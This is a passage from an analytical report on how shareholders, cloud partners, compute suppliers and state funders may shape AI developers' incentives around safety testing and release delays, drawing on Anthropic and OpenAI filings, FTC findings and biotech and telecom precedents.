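Under OpenAI's arrangement, unlike Anthropic's, attorneys general can go to court on behalf of people who own no shares. They have already changed one plan that investors wanted. When OpenAI dropped its proposal to end the nonprofit's control in May 2025, it said it had done so after hearing from civic leaders and talking with both attorneys general's offices. That plan concerned the company's legal form, though, and there is no well-known case in which the safety committee halted a profitable release. Attorneys general also have many other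 duties, and one without technical staff would find it hard to judge whether a model was safe to release. Fried and Reiter think the foundation's directors remain independent enough of investors to cause another crisis like the one in 2023.

OpenAI is preparing to list as well. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes OpenAI's June 2026 statement that it had "recently submitted a confidential S-1" but had not decided on the timing, and that "it may be a while". In mid-November, ABC News still described every listed public benefit corporation as much smaller than OpenAI. A confidential submission lets the US securities regulator review the documents before the public sees them, and the company must then publish them at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares. Outsiders will therefore have at least two weeks to check whether the published version keeps the foundation's power to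 appoint every director and its committee's power to halt a release.

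## Strategic corporate partners

Some of the largest shareholders in AI developers want more from them than a rising share price. Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic. Both sell it computing power, offer its Claude models to their customers, and build AI models that compete with Claude.

A venture fund gains only if its shares become more valuable, but a strategic investor can also gain through its own business. Unlike an acquirer, a strategic investor usually owns a minority of the developer and cannot simply give its managers orders. An ordinary supplier has no share in the developer's profits and little reason to care what the developer builds, as long as the supplier gets paid.

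Some deals fall between these types. In 2024 Microsoft, Google and Amazon hired the leaders of the AI start-ups Inflection, Character.AI and Adept, respectively, without buying the companies. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, describes such deals as typically combining the hiring with a licence for the start-up's technology.

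### Two views of a corporate investor

Many large companies invest in start-ups through a corporate venture fund, a subsidiary set up for the purpose. *Corporate Venture Capital, Value Creation, and Innovation* (Chemmanur, Loutskina and Tian, 2014) explains why such a fund might be more patient than an independent one. A corporate fund has no ten-year deadline for returning money, and its managers earn a salary and a bonus linked to the parent company's results rather than a fifth of the fund's profit. The parent may benefit from a start-up's technology even if the shares do badly, and its engineers may understand a risky idea that a financier would reject.

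The same features could make a corporate fund a worse investor. Managers whose bonus depends on the parent's results may use what they learn about a start-up to help the parent at the start-up's expense, so founders who expect to compete with the parent may avoid its money. The fund also depends on the parent's budget, which can shrink for reasons unrelated to the start-up.

A partner's other business could affect its view of a safety delay. Suppose a cloud company owns 15% of a developer and sells the developer's models to its own customers. A three-month delay for tests would cost the developer $1 billion in profit and the cloud company $300 million in lost sales. Including its $150 million share of the developer's loss, the cloud company would lose $450 million, three times as much as a venture fund with the same stake. But if the delayed product competed with the cloud company's own chatbot,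 the delay might raise the cloud company's profits by $300 million. It would then be $150 million better off and have a financial reason to support the tests.

A partner may also have more to lose from an accident than the developer's other shareholders do. If it has built the model into office software that most large businesses use, a serious failure could cost it much more than its shares in the developer are worth. It might therefore want more testing than those shareholders do, at least for accidents its own customers would notice.

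### Evidence from corporate venture funds

Chemmanur and colleagues tested whether start-ups with corporate backers are more innovative, using American companies that had venture backing before going public. In a 2011 draft, they identified 926 corporate funds. On average, companies with at least one corporate backer produced 4.0 patents a year, compared with 1.6 for companies with only independent backers.

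These averages exaggerate the effect of the funding because the two groups differed in other ways. After controlling for size, research spending and similar factors, the published study found that companies with corporate backers produced 26.9% more patents in the three years before listing, and those patents received 17.6% more citations. In the four years from the listing onwards, they produced 44.9% more patents, with 13.2% more citations each. The companies with corporate backers were also younger, riskier and less profitable, so corporate funds were not simply choosing safe, established businesses.

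The economists tried to separate influence from selection in two ways. They first matched companies that looked alike when they went public, which gave similar results. But corporate funds might have taken only their most inventive companies public, so the economists also collected patent records for all venture-backed start-ups, including those that failed, and compared how each one's patent output changed after its first investment. Start-ups whose first money came from a corporate fund had produced about as many patents as the others before that investment, but they produced more over the next five years.

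Chemmanur and colleagues propose two explanations. The first is that the parent company's knowledge may have helped start-ups, which were more inventive when their technology was close to the parent's business. The second is that corporate funds are more tolerant of failure. By Tian and Wang's measure, they kept funding struggling companies for longer than independent funds did. Chemmanur and colleagues accept that corporate funds may also be better at spotting companies that are about to become inventive.

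This supports the view that corporate investors can be patient, but it does not rule out that they steer a start-up's research. A start-up that moved its research towards the parent's needs might produce more patents because it was working on problems the parent understood. The founders with the most reason to fear a corporate investor may also have refused its money, which would leave them out of the corporate group. The study counts a company as having corporate backing if just one of its investors was a corporate fund, a much looser tie than the one between OpenAI and Microsoft. Alliances between biotechnology firms and drug companies are probably a closer match, because the drug company often pays for most of the project and the contract sets out who decides what.

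### Control and cash in biotechnology

In an alliance, a drug company pays for a small firm's research in return for rights to the resulting product. According to *Biotech-Pharmaceutical Alliances as a Signal of Asset and Firm Quality* (2005), biotechnology companies raised $6.2 billion this way in 1998, three times what they raised from private investors and the stock market combined. They relied on alliances most when their share prices were low.

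*The Control of Technology Alliances* (Lerner and Merges, 1998) examined 200 alliances signed between 1980 and 1995 and counted how many of 25 control rights each contract gave to the funder. These included the rights to manage clinical trials, take over marketing and block other uses of the technology by owning patents. One of the most common was the right to shelve a project. Among the alliances that gave the funder this right, 33% also let it delay publications and 17% let it suppress them. Only 20% gave it a seat on the small firm's board, so most of its power came from the contract.

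Small firms with less money gave up more control. In one version of the calculation, a firm with no equity and no relevant patents gave up nearly ten of the 25 rights, and each additional $100 million of equity (in 1995 dollars) let a firm keep about one more. Firms with more patents kept more rights if they were well funded, but gave up more if they were poorly funded. The effect of money was clear, but the firms' finances, their patents and the state of the stock market together explained only about 5% of the differences between contracts.

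The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explained in a 1994 theory why this can be wasteful. Suppose a project will be worth $100 million if the small firm controls it and $80 million if the drug company does, because the small firm's scientists work better when they make the decisions. If the small firm has control, each side gets $50 million. If the drug company has control, it gets $70 million and the small firm gets $10 million. The small firm would gain $40 million from control and the drug company would lose only $20 million, so the small firm could pay $30 million for it and leave both sides better off. But if the small firm has no cash, it can't make that payment, so the drug company takes control and the project is worth $20 million less.

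In January 1978, the drug developer ALZA had little more than $1 million in the bank and was spending $2 million a month more than it earned, so it had only enough cash for two or three weeks. The Swiss company Ciba-Geigy rescued it and in return got eight of the eleven board seats, 80% of the votes, the right to license any ALZA product and a veto over other alliances. Lerner and Merges point out that Ciba-Geigy may have had a good reason to want control, since ALZA's managers had directed their research badly. But ALZA's researchers often worked around Ciba-Geigy's managers or ignored them, and in 1981 Ciba-Geigy gave up and sold its shares back.

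The allergy drug developer ImmuLogic feared that a partner would drag out negotiations until ImmuLogic had almost run out of money. It therefore went public in May 1991, then signed an alliance that December in which it kept an equal say in American marketing plans.

A firm that keeps control of its work can still lose its partner. Repligen had $33 million in cash in 1991. When it formed an alliance with Eli Lilly the next year, it kept control of manufacturing and much of the development of its main drug. Lilly extended the project in June 1995 but cancelled it three months later because Lilly's priorities had changed.

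*Do equity financing cycles matter?* (Lerner, Shane and Tsai, 2003) examined the outcomes of 200 alliances from the same period. Those signed when biotechnology firms could raise little money elsewhere were more likely to give the larger partner most of the control, and were significantly less successful. An earlier version (Lerner and Tsai, 2000) found the poor results specifically among alliances signed when funding was scarce that gave the larger partner most of the control. The Business of Biotechnology's *Biotech-Pharma Alliances*, an excerpt from a book on the industry, describes alliances signed when funding was scarce as less likely to produce an approved drug.

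Firms that accept bad terms may have worse drugs to begin with, which would also explain the failures. But the partners were unusually likely to renegotiate these alliances when financial markets improved. If the terms had been the best ones for the project, the partners would have had little reason to change them just because other companies' share prices rose.

An alliance could still be better on average than working alone, even though some alliances do worse because the small firm gave up too much control. Danzon, Nicholson and Pereira found that drugs developed in alliances were more likely to succeed in the second and third phases of clinical trials, especially when the partner was a large company. Large companies have more experience running complex trials, and they may also pick the best drugs.

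Drug approval is slightly closer to a measure of safety than a patent count is, because regulators check whether a drug is safe as well as whether it works. This also limits the comparison with AI, because a drug company cannot reach the market sooner by skipping required trials, whereas an AI developer and its partner decide many of their own tests.

### The rights that cloud companies obtained

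The FTC staff studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. By January 2025, the publicly reported investments were $13.75 billion from Microsoft, $8 billion from Amazon and $2.55 billion from Google. The FTC ordered all five companies to hand over internal documents, which covered events up to September 2024. The contracts varied, and the published report often conceals which company a passage refers to.

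| Right | What FTC staff found | How it could affect safety |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | In at least one partnership, the cloud company's executives could advise the developer. At least one also received advance notice of important decisions. | The partner can object to a delay, or ask for one, before the public hears about it. |
| Exclusivity and equal treatment | At least one developer could not release a new model itself before it was on the partner's cloud. | A developer may find it harder to try out a model with a few of its own customers first. |
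| Information | Partners variously saw customer numbers, weekly revenue trends, model designs and training methods. | The partner can copy safety techniques, but also capabilities, and may know when the developer is short of money. |
| Revenue shares | Partners received income from sales of the developer's models, reportedly including sales through the developer's own service. | The partner loses income if a release is late. |

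A partner that receives only a share of revenue, like the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation with its royalties, has little reason to object to a larger safety budget. If the partner also owns shares, it bears part of the cost of that budget.

The internal documents partly support both views of corporate investors. One cloud company described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive, which suggests it would eventually need the developer less. Executives at one cloud company agreed that it made little sense to pay for both their own development and their partner's. A company that relies on its partner's models has a strong interest in the partner's long-term success, but it has few alternatives if the partner decides to hold back a model.

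Companies shared some of the information through their staff. In at least one partnership, engineers could spend most of their time inside the other company, and one respondent called embedded staff "the primary vehicle" for sharing technology. Such engineers might spread good safety practices, but they might also make it harder for a developer to keep a dangerous technique to itself.

The last column of the table therefore lists possibilities. The FTC asked about product releases, oversight rights and competition, but not specifically about safety tests, and its staff did not report a case in which a partner had used any of these rights to change a safety test.

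### Microsoft's influence over OpenAI

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, when it also became the company's exclusive cloud provider, and it later built a supercomputer solely for OpenAI's use. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, sat on both companies' boards for more than three years, until he left OpenAI's in March 2023.

Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, and no observer at its meetings, when the directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. It learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Within three days, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft. A Federal Trade Commission report quotes Nadella as saying at the time that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation".

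Microsoft's position was strong because it had a licence to the technology, the computers to run it and enough money to hire almost everyone. It did not cause the revolt by itself, since the employees had their own reasons to want Altman back, including loyalty and the value of their stakes in the company. But its job offer made their threat to leave believable, because they could go without losing their income or their research. Microsoft had powerful influence without votes, although the directors' decision was not about whether to release a model.

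Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint board to review the safety of new products. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without the board's prior approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the *New York Times* in 2024, and Microsoft confirmed it after first denying it. Microsoft already had the model, so it did not need to pressure OpenAI to allow the test. No serious harm from the test is publicly known, and a single lapse may reflect poor communication between two large companies. Still, the incident shows that the strength of a safety review depends on the developer's control over its partner's copy of the model.

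Under OpenAI's early terms, Microsoft's licence did not cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when such a system existed, so in principle it could have kept the company's most powerful and dangerous models away from its largest investor.

The companies changed this when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Microsoft received about 27% of the new company, and the new terms extended its licence to OpenAI's models to 2032 and added models developed after AGI, subject to safety guardrails. An independent panel would have to confirm any announcement that OpenAI had reached AGI. This prevented OpenAI from announcing AGI merely to escape a commercial contract, but it also meant the board could no longer withhold post-AGI models from Microsoft on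 its own judgment. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's profits, reportedly capped at $92 billion until then, became an ordinary, uncapped shareholding.

OpenAI also gained more freedom to choose who supplied its computing power. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply it in January 2025, and in October it gave up its right to match other suppliers' offers. This looks a lot like the biotechnology alliances that partners renegotiated when money became easier to find. In 2019 few companies would have given OpenAI a billion dollars, but by 2025 several were competing to supply it. OpenAI was still not entirely free to set its terms, because it needed Microsoft's agreement to reorganise.

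### Amazon and Google at Anthropic

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) gives the stakes the two companies were due to hold in Anthropic after the listing and the private sale. At the listing price, Amazon's stake would be worth roughly $206 billion and Google's $192 billion. These shares carry no general voting rights. Anthropic says they generally become voting shares if either company sells them to an unrelated buyer, but the founders would keep their majority.

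Amazon and Google could still influence Anthropic as suppliers of its computers and sellers of its models. Either could be slow to provide additional computers, or could promote other models to its cloud customers. Either could also threaten to sell its Anthropic shares, which would probably lower the price and worry employees who own stock. That threat is not very convincing, because a 10% fall in Anthropic's share price would reduce the value of Amazon's stake by about $20 billion.

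Anthropic also benefits from having two partners that compete. At least one cloud company wrote in internal documents that its partnership would keep a major AI developer from training its models only on a competitor's chips. A partner with that aim has good reason not to drive the developer away. If Amazon objected to a delayed release, Anthropic could move some of its work to Google, although its engineers would need time to adapt the software and its contracts might limit the move.

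After its listing, Anthropic looks more like ImmuLogic than ALZA, because it has too much cash for either partner to force a quick decision by withholding new investment. Its position was weaker in its early years, when it had much less cash and fewer sources of computing power. Terms it accepted then may still apply, because a company usually can't cancel a contract just because it has become richer.

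There is no well-known case of Amazon or Google making Anthropic release a model early, cancel a safety test or hold a model back. Such pressure would probably be private, and Anthropic's managers might take their partners' wishes into account without being asked. But Anthropic has had strong reasons of its own to release models quickly, including competition from OpenAI and Google, so a fast release is poor evidence that a partner demanded it.

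### What competition authorities decided

Competition authorities have examined these partnerships more closely than anyone else outside the companies. In March 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft had gained "material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy in 2019. Material influence is the lowest level of control that UK merger law recognises. The authority did not find that Microsoft had since gained actual control, so it had no new merger to review. The European Commission concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI.

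The UK authority's finding supports the view that a strategic investor can influence a company without holding a majority of its shares or votes. Commercial policy includes what a company sells and when, which are also among the main decisions in a safe release. But the authority only had to show that Microsoft could influence OpenAI, not that it had done so.

The authority found that Google, by contrast, had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In 2024, it also closed its investigation of Amazon's partnership with Anthropic because Anthropic's British business was too small to meet the legal thresholds. That decision does not show how much influence Amazon has.

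In the United States, the FTC staff listed risks to watch, including the cost to developers of changing cloud companies and the partners' access to sensitive information, but did not decide whether the partnerships broke the law or harmed competition. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in the FTC's announcement that such partnerships "can create lock-in". *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) supported publishing the contract terms but objected to the list of risks as speculation from a quick study of only three partnerships. Ferguson had a point, since the staff had put any judgment about competition outside the report's scope. He became the FTC's chair a few days later. That August, the law firm Troutman's review, *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), considered the report's significance under the new administration uncertain.

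## Compute-for-equity deals

Anthropic has committed to spending far more on computing from Amazon and Google than the two companies have invested in it, and chip makers now make similar deals. A supplier that invests in a customer can profit from the customer's payments as well as from its shares, and the payments may be worth more. Whether this makes a developer less careful depends on what it owes and when, which varies a lot between deals that news reports describe in similar terms.

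### Four kinds of deal

A supplier can pay for its shares in computing credits, which the developer can spend only on that supplier's machines. According to press reports, a large part of Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019 was credits for its Azure cloud, though the exact split is not public. The developer can't use credits for salaries, but spending them creates no debt, so it could use three months' worth on safety tests without having to pay for them later.

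A supplier can instead invest cash while the developer signs a purchase commitment, a contract to pay for a set amount of future computing capacity, often whether or not the developer uses it. According to AllMind, in November 2025 Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Azure. The developer still owes the payments it committed to after it has spent the investment. It may also have limited choice in how to spend the cash, since FTC staff found that cloud companies required developers to spend much of the investment on the investor's own cloud.

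With warrants, the shares go in the opposite direction, because the customer gets the right to buy the supplier's shares cheaply. The chip maker AMD gave OpenAI warrants in October 2025, when OpenAI agreed to buy six gigawatts of its AI chips, measured by the electricity they use. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. OpenAI may eventually buy up to 160 million AMD shares, at one cent each according to Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026). In return, AMD gets a very large customer but no claim on OpenAI's profits.

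Finally, a supplier can lend the developer money to pay the supplier's own bills. Broadcom, which develops Google's TPU chips with Google, has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion towards a five-year chip lease worth $125.2 billion, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. Anthropic would receive no cash. It would give Broadcom notes, which are formal promises to pay, in place of rent, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them while in breach of the agreement. Interest compounds quarterly, so a $1 billion note left unpaid for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion at 9% and $1.90 billion at 13%.

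The Broadcom notes can also convert into Anthropic shares. Unlike an ordinary lender, Broadcom could then gain if Anthropic became hugely successful, so it may be more willing to see Anthropic take risks.

### What the supplier gains

Suppose a supplier invests $10 billion in a developer for 5% of its shares, and the developer commits to buying $30 billion of computing over five years. If the supplier's gross margin is 50%, it earns $15 billion from the contract after the direct cost of providing the computing. Even if the shares become worthless, the supplier gains $5 billion overall, provided the developer pays its bills.

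Now suppose the developer is considering ordering another $1 billion of computing that it doesn't need. The order would earn the supplier $500 million. It would also lower the developer's value by $1 billion, but the supplier's 5% share of that loss is only $50 million, so it would still gain $450 million. A venture fund with the same stake would oppose the order. To make $500 million from its shares instead, the supplier would need the developer's value to rise by $10 billion. The supplier therefore gains more from selling more computing than from making its customer more profitable.

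The developer owes $500 million a month whatever it releases, so a three-month delay costs the supplier nothing under the contract. The supplier would still like the developer to grow and sign a bigger contract. But a supplier that sells only computing should be more willing to accept delays for safety tests than a venture fund, or than a cloud company that resells the delayed model.

The supplier also needs the developer to survive for at least 40 months, the time it takes to recover its $10 billion at $250 million of gross profit a month. If an accident bankrupted the developer after two years, the supplier would have earned $6 billion and would be $4 billion short. It therefore has a financial reason to care about accidents that would ruin the developer early in the contract. It has much less reason to care about harm to outsiders that leaves the developer able to pay.

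The example assumes that the developer would not have bought the computing without the investment. If it would have bought the same amount anyway, the supplier got only the shares for its $10 billion, like any other investor.

Nvidia's investments raise this question most clearly, since many of them go to companies that use its chips. It has stakes in Safe Superintelligence and Anthropic, and in September 2025 it signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages as OpenAI installed ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. That plan did not become a binding contract. Nvidia instead put $30 billion into OpenAI's 2026 funding round, reportedly without tying the money to installations. The staged payments would have given OpenAI a reason to install chips quickly, whereas a plain purchase of shares does not.

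Nvidia's gross margin has been above 70% in recent years. If a developer spends a dollar of Nvidia's investment on chips it would not otherwise have bought, more than 70 cents comes back to Nvidia as gross profit, so Nvidia gets a dollar's worth of shares for less than 30 cents. But AI chips have often been scarce, and Nvidia could probably have sold many of them to other buyers. In that case, it paid close to full price for its shares, and its investment added less computing capacity to the world than the circular flow of money suggests.

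### AMD's warrant

AMD says the first part of OpenAI's warrant vests, or becomes usable, when OpenAI deploys its first gigawatt of AMD chips. The remaining parts vest as purchases rise to six gigawatts. OpenAI says vesting also requires AMD's share price to reach certain targets and OpenAI to meet technical and commercial milestones. The share-price target for the last part is $600.

*AMD (NASDAQ: AMD) Warrants Could Hand OpenAI And Meta $145 Billion In Stock* (Scott, 2026) valued OpenAI's full warrant at about $72.6 billion in late November 2026, or roughly $454 a share. OpenAI would pay $1.6 million for all the shares. It could not get the full $72.6 billion at that share price, because the last part of the warrant would not vest. If the full warrant did vest at $454 a share, it would amount to a discount of about $12 billion a gigawatt, paid for by AMD's other shareholders. AMD gave Meta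 a similar warrant, and *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar* (Colliander, 2026) reports that the two customers would together own about a sixth of AMD if they exercised both warrants in full.

The warrant rewards OpenAI for installing chips, not for releasing models. OpenAI could run six months of safety tests on its first gigawatt without losing that part of the warrant. But it could hardly afford six gigawatts of chips without selling something that runs on them, so the warrant probably adds to the pressure for revenue through the size of the order. OpenAI also has a new reason to avoid news that would lower AMD's share price, such as a sudden cut in OpenAI's computing plans.

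### Anthropic's bills

Anthropic's filings describe in unusual detail what a developer owes its suppliers. Its amended filing of November 10 puts its compute commitments at $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of that before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. The $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026 is less than 8% of the total.

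The terms for ending a compute contract matter as much as the amounts committed. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) sets out the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Anthropic could end some of its contracts.

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | What happens if Anthropic wants less |
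|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | It pays the difference, unless Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | It pays the difference, unless Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Mid-2033 | It can cancel only for a serious breach, or the parts Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
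| Broadcom | $125.2 billion lease | Five-year term | A default could make much of the lease due immediately |

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts a narrower set of Anthropic contracts, worth $671.5 billion, and classifies $441.7 billion of that as non-cancelable. It puts OpenAI's contracts at $730.4 billion, but most have no published cancellation terms, so outsiders can't tell which company has more freedom to slow down.

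Other companies build capacity based on these promises. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not yet started, while it spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) points out that Anthropic's promise to pay lets the owners of that capacity finance it. Those owners and their lenders have no vote at Anthropic, but they too depend on its revenue.

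### Money that depended on targets

Some of the suppliers' funding was conditional. Under a March 2026 agreement, Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic shares and offered up to $20 billion more. The additional money depended on conditions in certain computing contracts and on Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months, and Google could defer payments if revenue fell short. Amazon offered up to $15 billion, in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic reached computing-capacity milestones.

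AMD also tied its investment to hardware. *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs* (James, 2026) reports that AMD agreed in July to supply Anthropic with two gigawatts of chips and invest up to $5 billion. The money would arrive as the companies delivered and deployed the chips.

Google's revenue condition is the kind of reward Holmstrom and Milgrom warn about, because postponing a release for safety reasons could push Anthropic's revenue below the target. The capacity milestones are less troubling because Anthropic could meet them and still hold back a model. Rijo notes that the public versions of the contracts redact Google's revenue targets and Amazon's capacity targets. This makes it hard to judge how long a delay it would have taken to put Google's money at risk, although Anthropic says its revenue has historically exceeded the targets.

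At the listing, Google bought about $10 billion of shares and AMD bought $2.5 billion. Zinner explains that these purchases counted towards the companies' earlier offers, so $12.5 billion of conditional funding became cash that Anthropic can spend as it likes. This left $10 billion of Google's offer and $2.5 billion of AMD's.

Anthropic now has much less reason to worry about Google's revenue targets. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments in September and kept about $117 billion from the listing, so Google's remaining $10 billion is about 4% of what it already has. The targets could matter again in a bad year, when Anthropic would be both short of cash and missing them. Broadcom's loan has a similar weakness, because certain defaults could make a large part of the chip lease due at once and limit Anthropic's use of the $42 billion meant to help pay for it.

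### The cost of waiting

A fixed bill makes delay more expensive because the developer can't save money by using fewer computers while it waits. The developer in the earlier example owes $500 million a month. Suppose its older models earn $400 million a month, and a new model would raise this to $700 million but need another $100 million of computing to serve the extra customers.

If the developer paid only for the computing it used, a month's delay would lose it $300 million in revenue but save $100 million in computing, a net cost of $200 million. Under the fixed contract, it saves nothing on computing, so the delay costs the full $300 million, or 50% more. That is still well below the $500 million bill because its older models still bring in revenue.

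Revenue from older models also makes the developer's savings last longer. Leaving aside salaries and other costs, its revenue during the delay falls $100 million a month short of the bill, so savings of $1.2 billion would last a year. A start-up with the same bill and savings but no product would run out of money in less than two and a half months. Fixed bills are therefore most dangerous for a developer that has made large commitments before it has anything to sell.

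However, revenue from the older models may fall. If a rival's release cut it by a quarter, the monthly shortfall in the example would double. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay by usage (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Many of them can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

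Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $17.0 billion, or $5.7 billion a month. Its commitments over the following year were slightly higher, averaging $5.9 billion a month. Revenue grew by about $5.4 billion from the previous quarter. Even if a single new model had produced all of that growth, holding the model back for the whole quarter would have cost about 2% of the cash Anthropic now has. The lasting loss could be larger, since some customers who left for a rival might not return.

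From October 2027 to the end of 2030, Anthropic's commitments rise to an average of about $9.8 billion a month, which is 73% more than its recent monthly revenue. If revenue stopped growing, the company would be roughly $163 billion short on these commitments by the end of 2030. Its cash would cover that shortfall and leave about $86 billion for more than four years of salaries and other expenses. But Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for Google's chips between 2028 and 2031. The official total leaves out this spending, which could easily use up the remaining cash.

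The bills make it very hard for Anthropic to plan for several years of slow growth, though they don't force it to rush out any particular model next spring. Anthropic's filing says it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. The company could probably afford a three-month pause for tests, but might not be able to afford to stop building more capable models for three years.

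### Replies to the worry about fixed bills

A developer could resell the capacity it doesn't need. SpaceX, which trains its own Grok models, already sells computing capacity to Anthropic. The price in May was $1.25 billion a month, according to SpaceX's filing (quoted in Willison, 2026), and by October Anthropic expected to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity had arrived. Resale would work well for a developer that paused while its rivals were still short of computing capacity, but badly in a general slump, when many companies would be trying to sell at once. It is unclear how far Anthropic's contracts allow resale.

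The developer could also use the spare computers for safety research. A fixed contract makes this cheaper, because testing on an idle chip adds almost nothing to the bill. In the example, the $100 million of computing that the new model's customers would have used is available for tests during the delay. However, the developer could just as easily use those chips to train its next model faster.

Using several suppliers reduces each one's power over Anthropic, but it doesn't reduce the total bill, and Anthropic still owes every minimum payment. Shorter contracts carry a different risk. SpaceXAI, a competing AI developer, will soon be able to withdraw its capacity on 90 days' notice. A long commitment to Google or Amazon gives Anthropic some protection against such pressure.

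Anthropic's deal with SpaceXAI is also evidence that suppliers' investments did not create its demand for computing. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, though Zinner describes financing from Google, Amazon and Broadcom but none from SpaceXAI. Anthropic seems to order computing because its leaders expect to need it. Supplier financing probably lets it order more computing sooner than it otherwise could.

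Many safety researchers would add that a developer can't study frontier models without enough computing power. This is a good reason to have a lot of it, since some dangerous abilities may appear only in the largest models. It is a weaker reason to commit to fixed payments that run into the 2030s, because part of that capacity will serve customers, and a developer that wanted only to study large models would need far less.

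Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans its commitments around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. If those forecasts are right, Anthropic should have about a 90% chance of being able to pay its bills. That is fairly prudent by an investor's standards, but the forecasts may be wrong, and Anthropic has since signed several of its largest contracts. If growth fell below the planned scenario, Anthropic would be short of money when it might most need to be careful.

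### Vendor lending in telecoms

Telecom equipment makers lent heavily to their customers around 2000. Lucent had promised about $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees, nearly a quarter of its annual sales. Nortel had promised roughly $3.1 billion and Cisco $2.4 billion. Many of the borrowers were young companies building networks well before they had enough customers to pay for them.

One of these was Winstar, an American company that offered businesses fast wireless connections. In 1998 Lucent agreed to lend it up to $2 billion, and Winstar agreed to build its network with Lucent's help. As Winstar came to depend on the loans, Lucent pressed it to buy equipment it did not yet need, often near the end of a quarter, so that Lucent could report higher sales. In early 2001 Lucent refused to provide more money, and Winstar filed for bankruptcy that April. A US appeals court ruled in 2009 that Lucent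 had to return a $188 million loan repayment Winstar had made a few months before the bankruptcy, because Lucent had used its position as lender to control some of Winstar's decisions.

Lucent acted like the supplier in the invented example, which gains from an unnecessary order even though it owns part of the customer. This is a single case, and it harmed Winstar's finances and its other creditors, not public safety. An AI supplier that acted the same way would push a developer to take more chips than it needed. The developer might then release products early to pay for them, or it might just have more computing power for research.

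Broadcom's $42 billion offer is larger relative to its business than Lucent's lending was. It equals about 37% of the $115 billion in AI chip revenue that Broadcom projects for its 2027 financial year, and all of it would go to one customer, though over several years. But Anthropic has about $249 billion in cash and investments and can pay its rent without borrowing, whereas Winstar could not stay in business without Lucent. Broadcom would gain power similar to Lucent's over Winstar only if Anthropic's revenue fell short of expectations for a long time. A developer with no revenue and a single supplier would be in Winstar's position much sooner.

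Lucent also suffered when its customers failed. Its annual sales fell from about $38 billion in 1999 to about $12 billion in 2002, though part of the drop came from spinning off some of its businesses. It would have done better in the long run to lend less and let its customers grow more slowly. But the extra orders raised Lucent's sales each quarter, while the bad debts appeared a year or two later.

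## Government grants, contracts and state investment

A cloud company can put pressure on a developer through its funding, its shares in the developer and the computing power it supplies. A government can do the same, and it can also pass laws, open investigations and forbid other companies to deal with the developer. A developer that falls out with a state funder can therefore lose much more than the funding.

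### Four ways for a state to pay

| Form | What the state gets | Its main lever |
|---|---|---|
| Research grant | Knowledge, usually published, and no shares | Refusing the next grant |
| Procurement contract | A product or service for its own use | The contract's terms, and taking its business elsewhere |
| Free public computing time | Research it considers useful | Deciding who gets time and for how long |
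| Purchase of shares by a sovereign wealth fund | A claim on profit, and sometimes votes | Votes, and the prospect of more money |

A research grant funds an attempt, so a laboratory can usually keep the money if its idea fails. Under a procurement contract, the state buys something it intends to use, so it has a reason to care what the product can do and what it refuses to do. A state can also provide computing time on a public machine, such as the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. The developer cannot use this time to pay salaries, but does not have to recover its cost from future sales. A sovereign wealth fund invests a state's savings, often from oil and gas, and its managers may want a profit, a strategic advantage for their country, or both.

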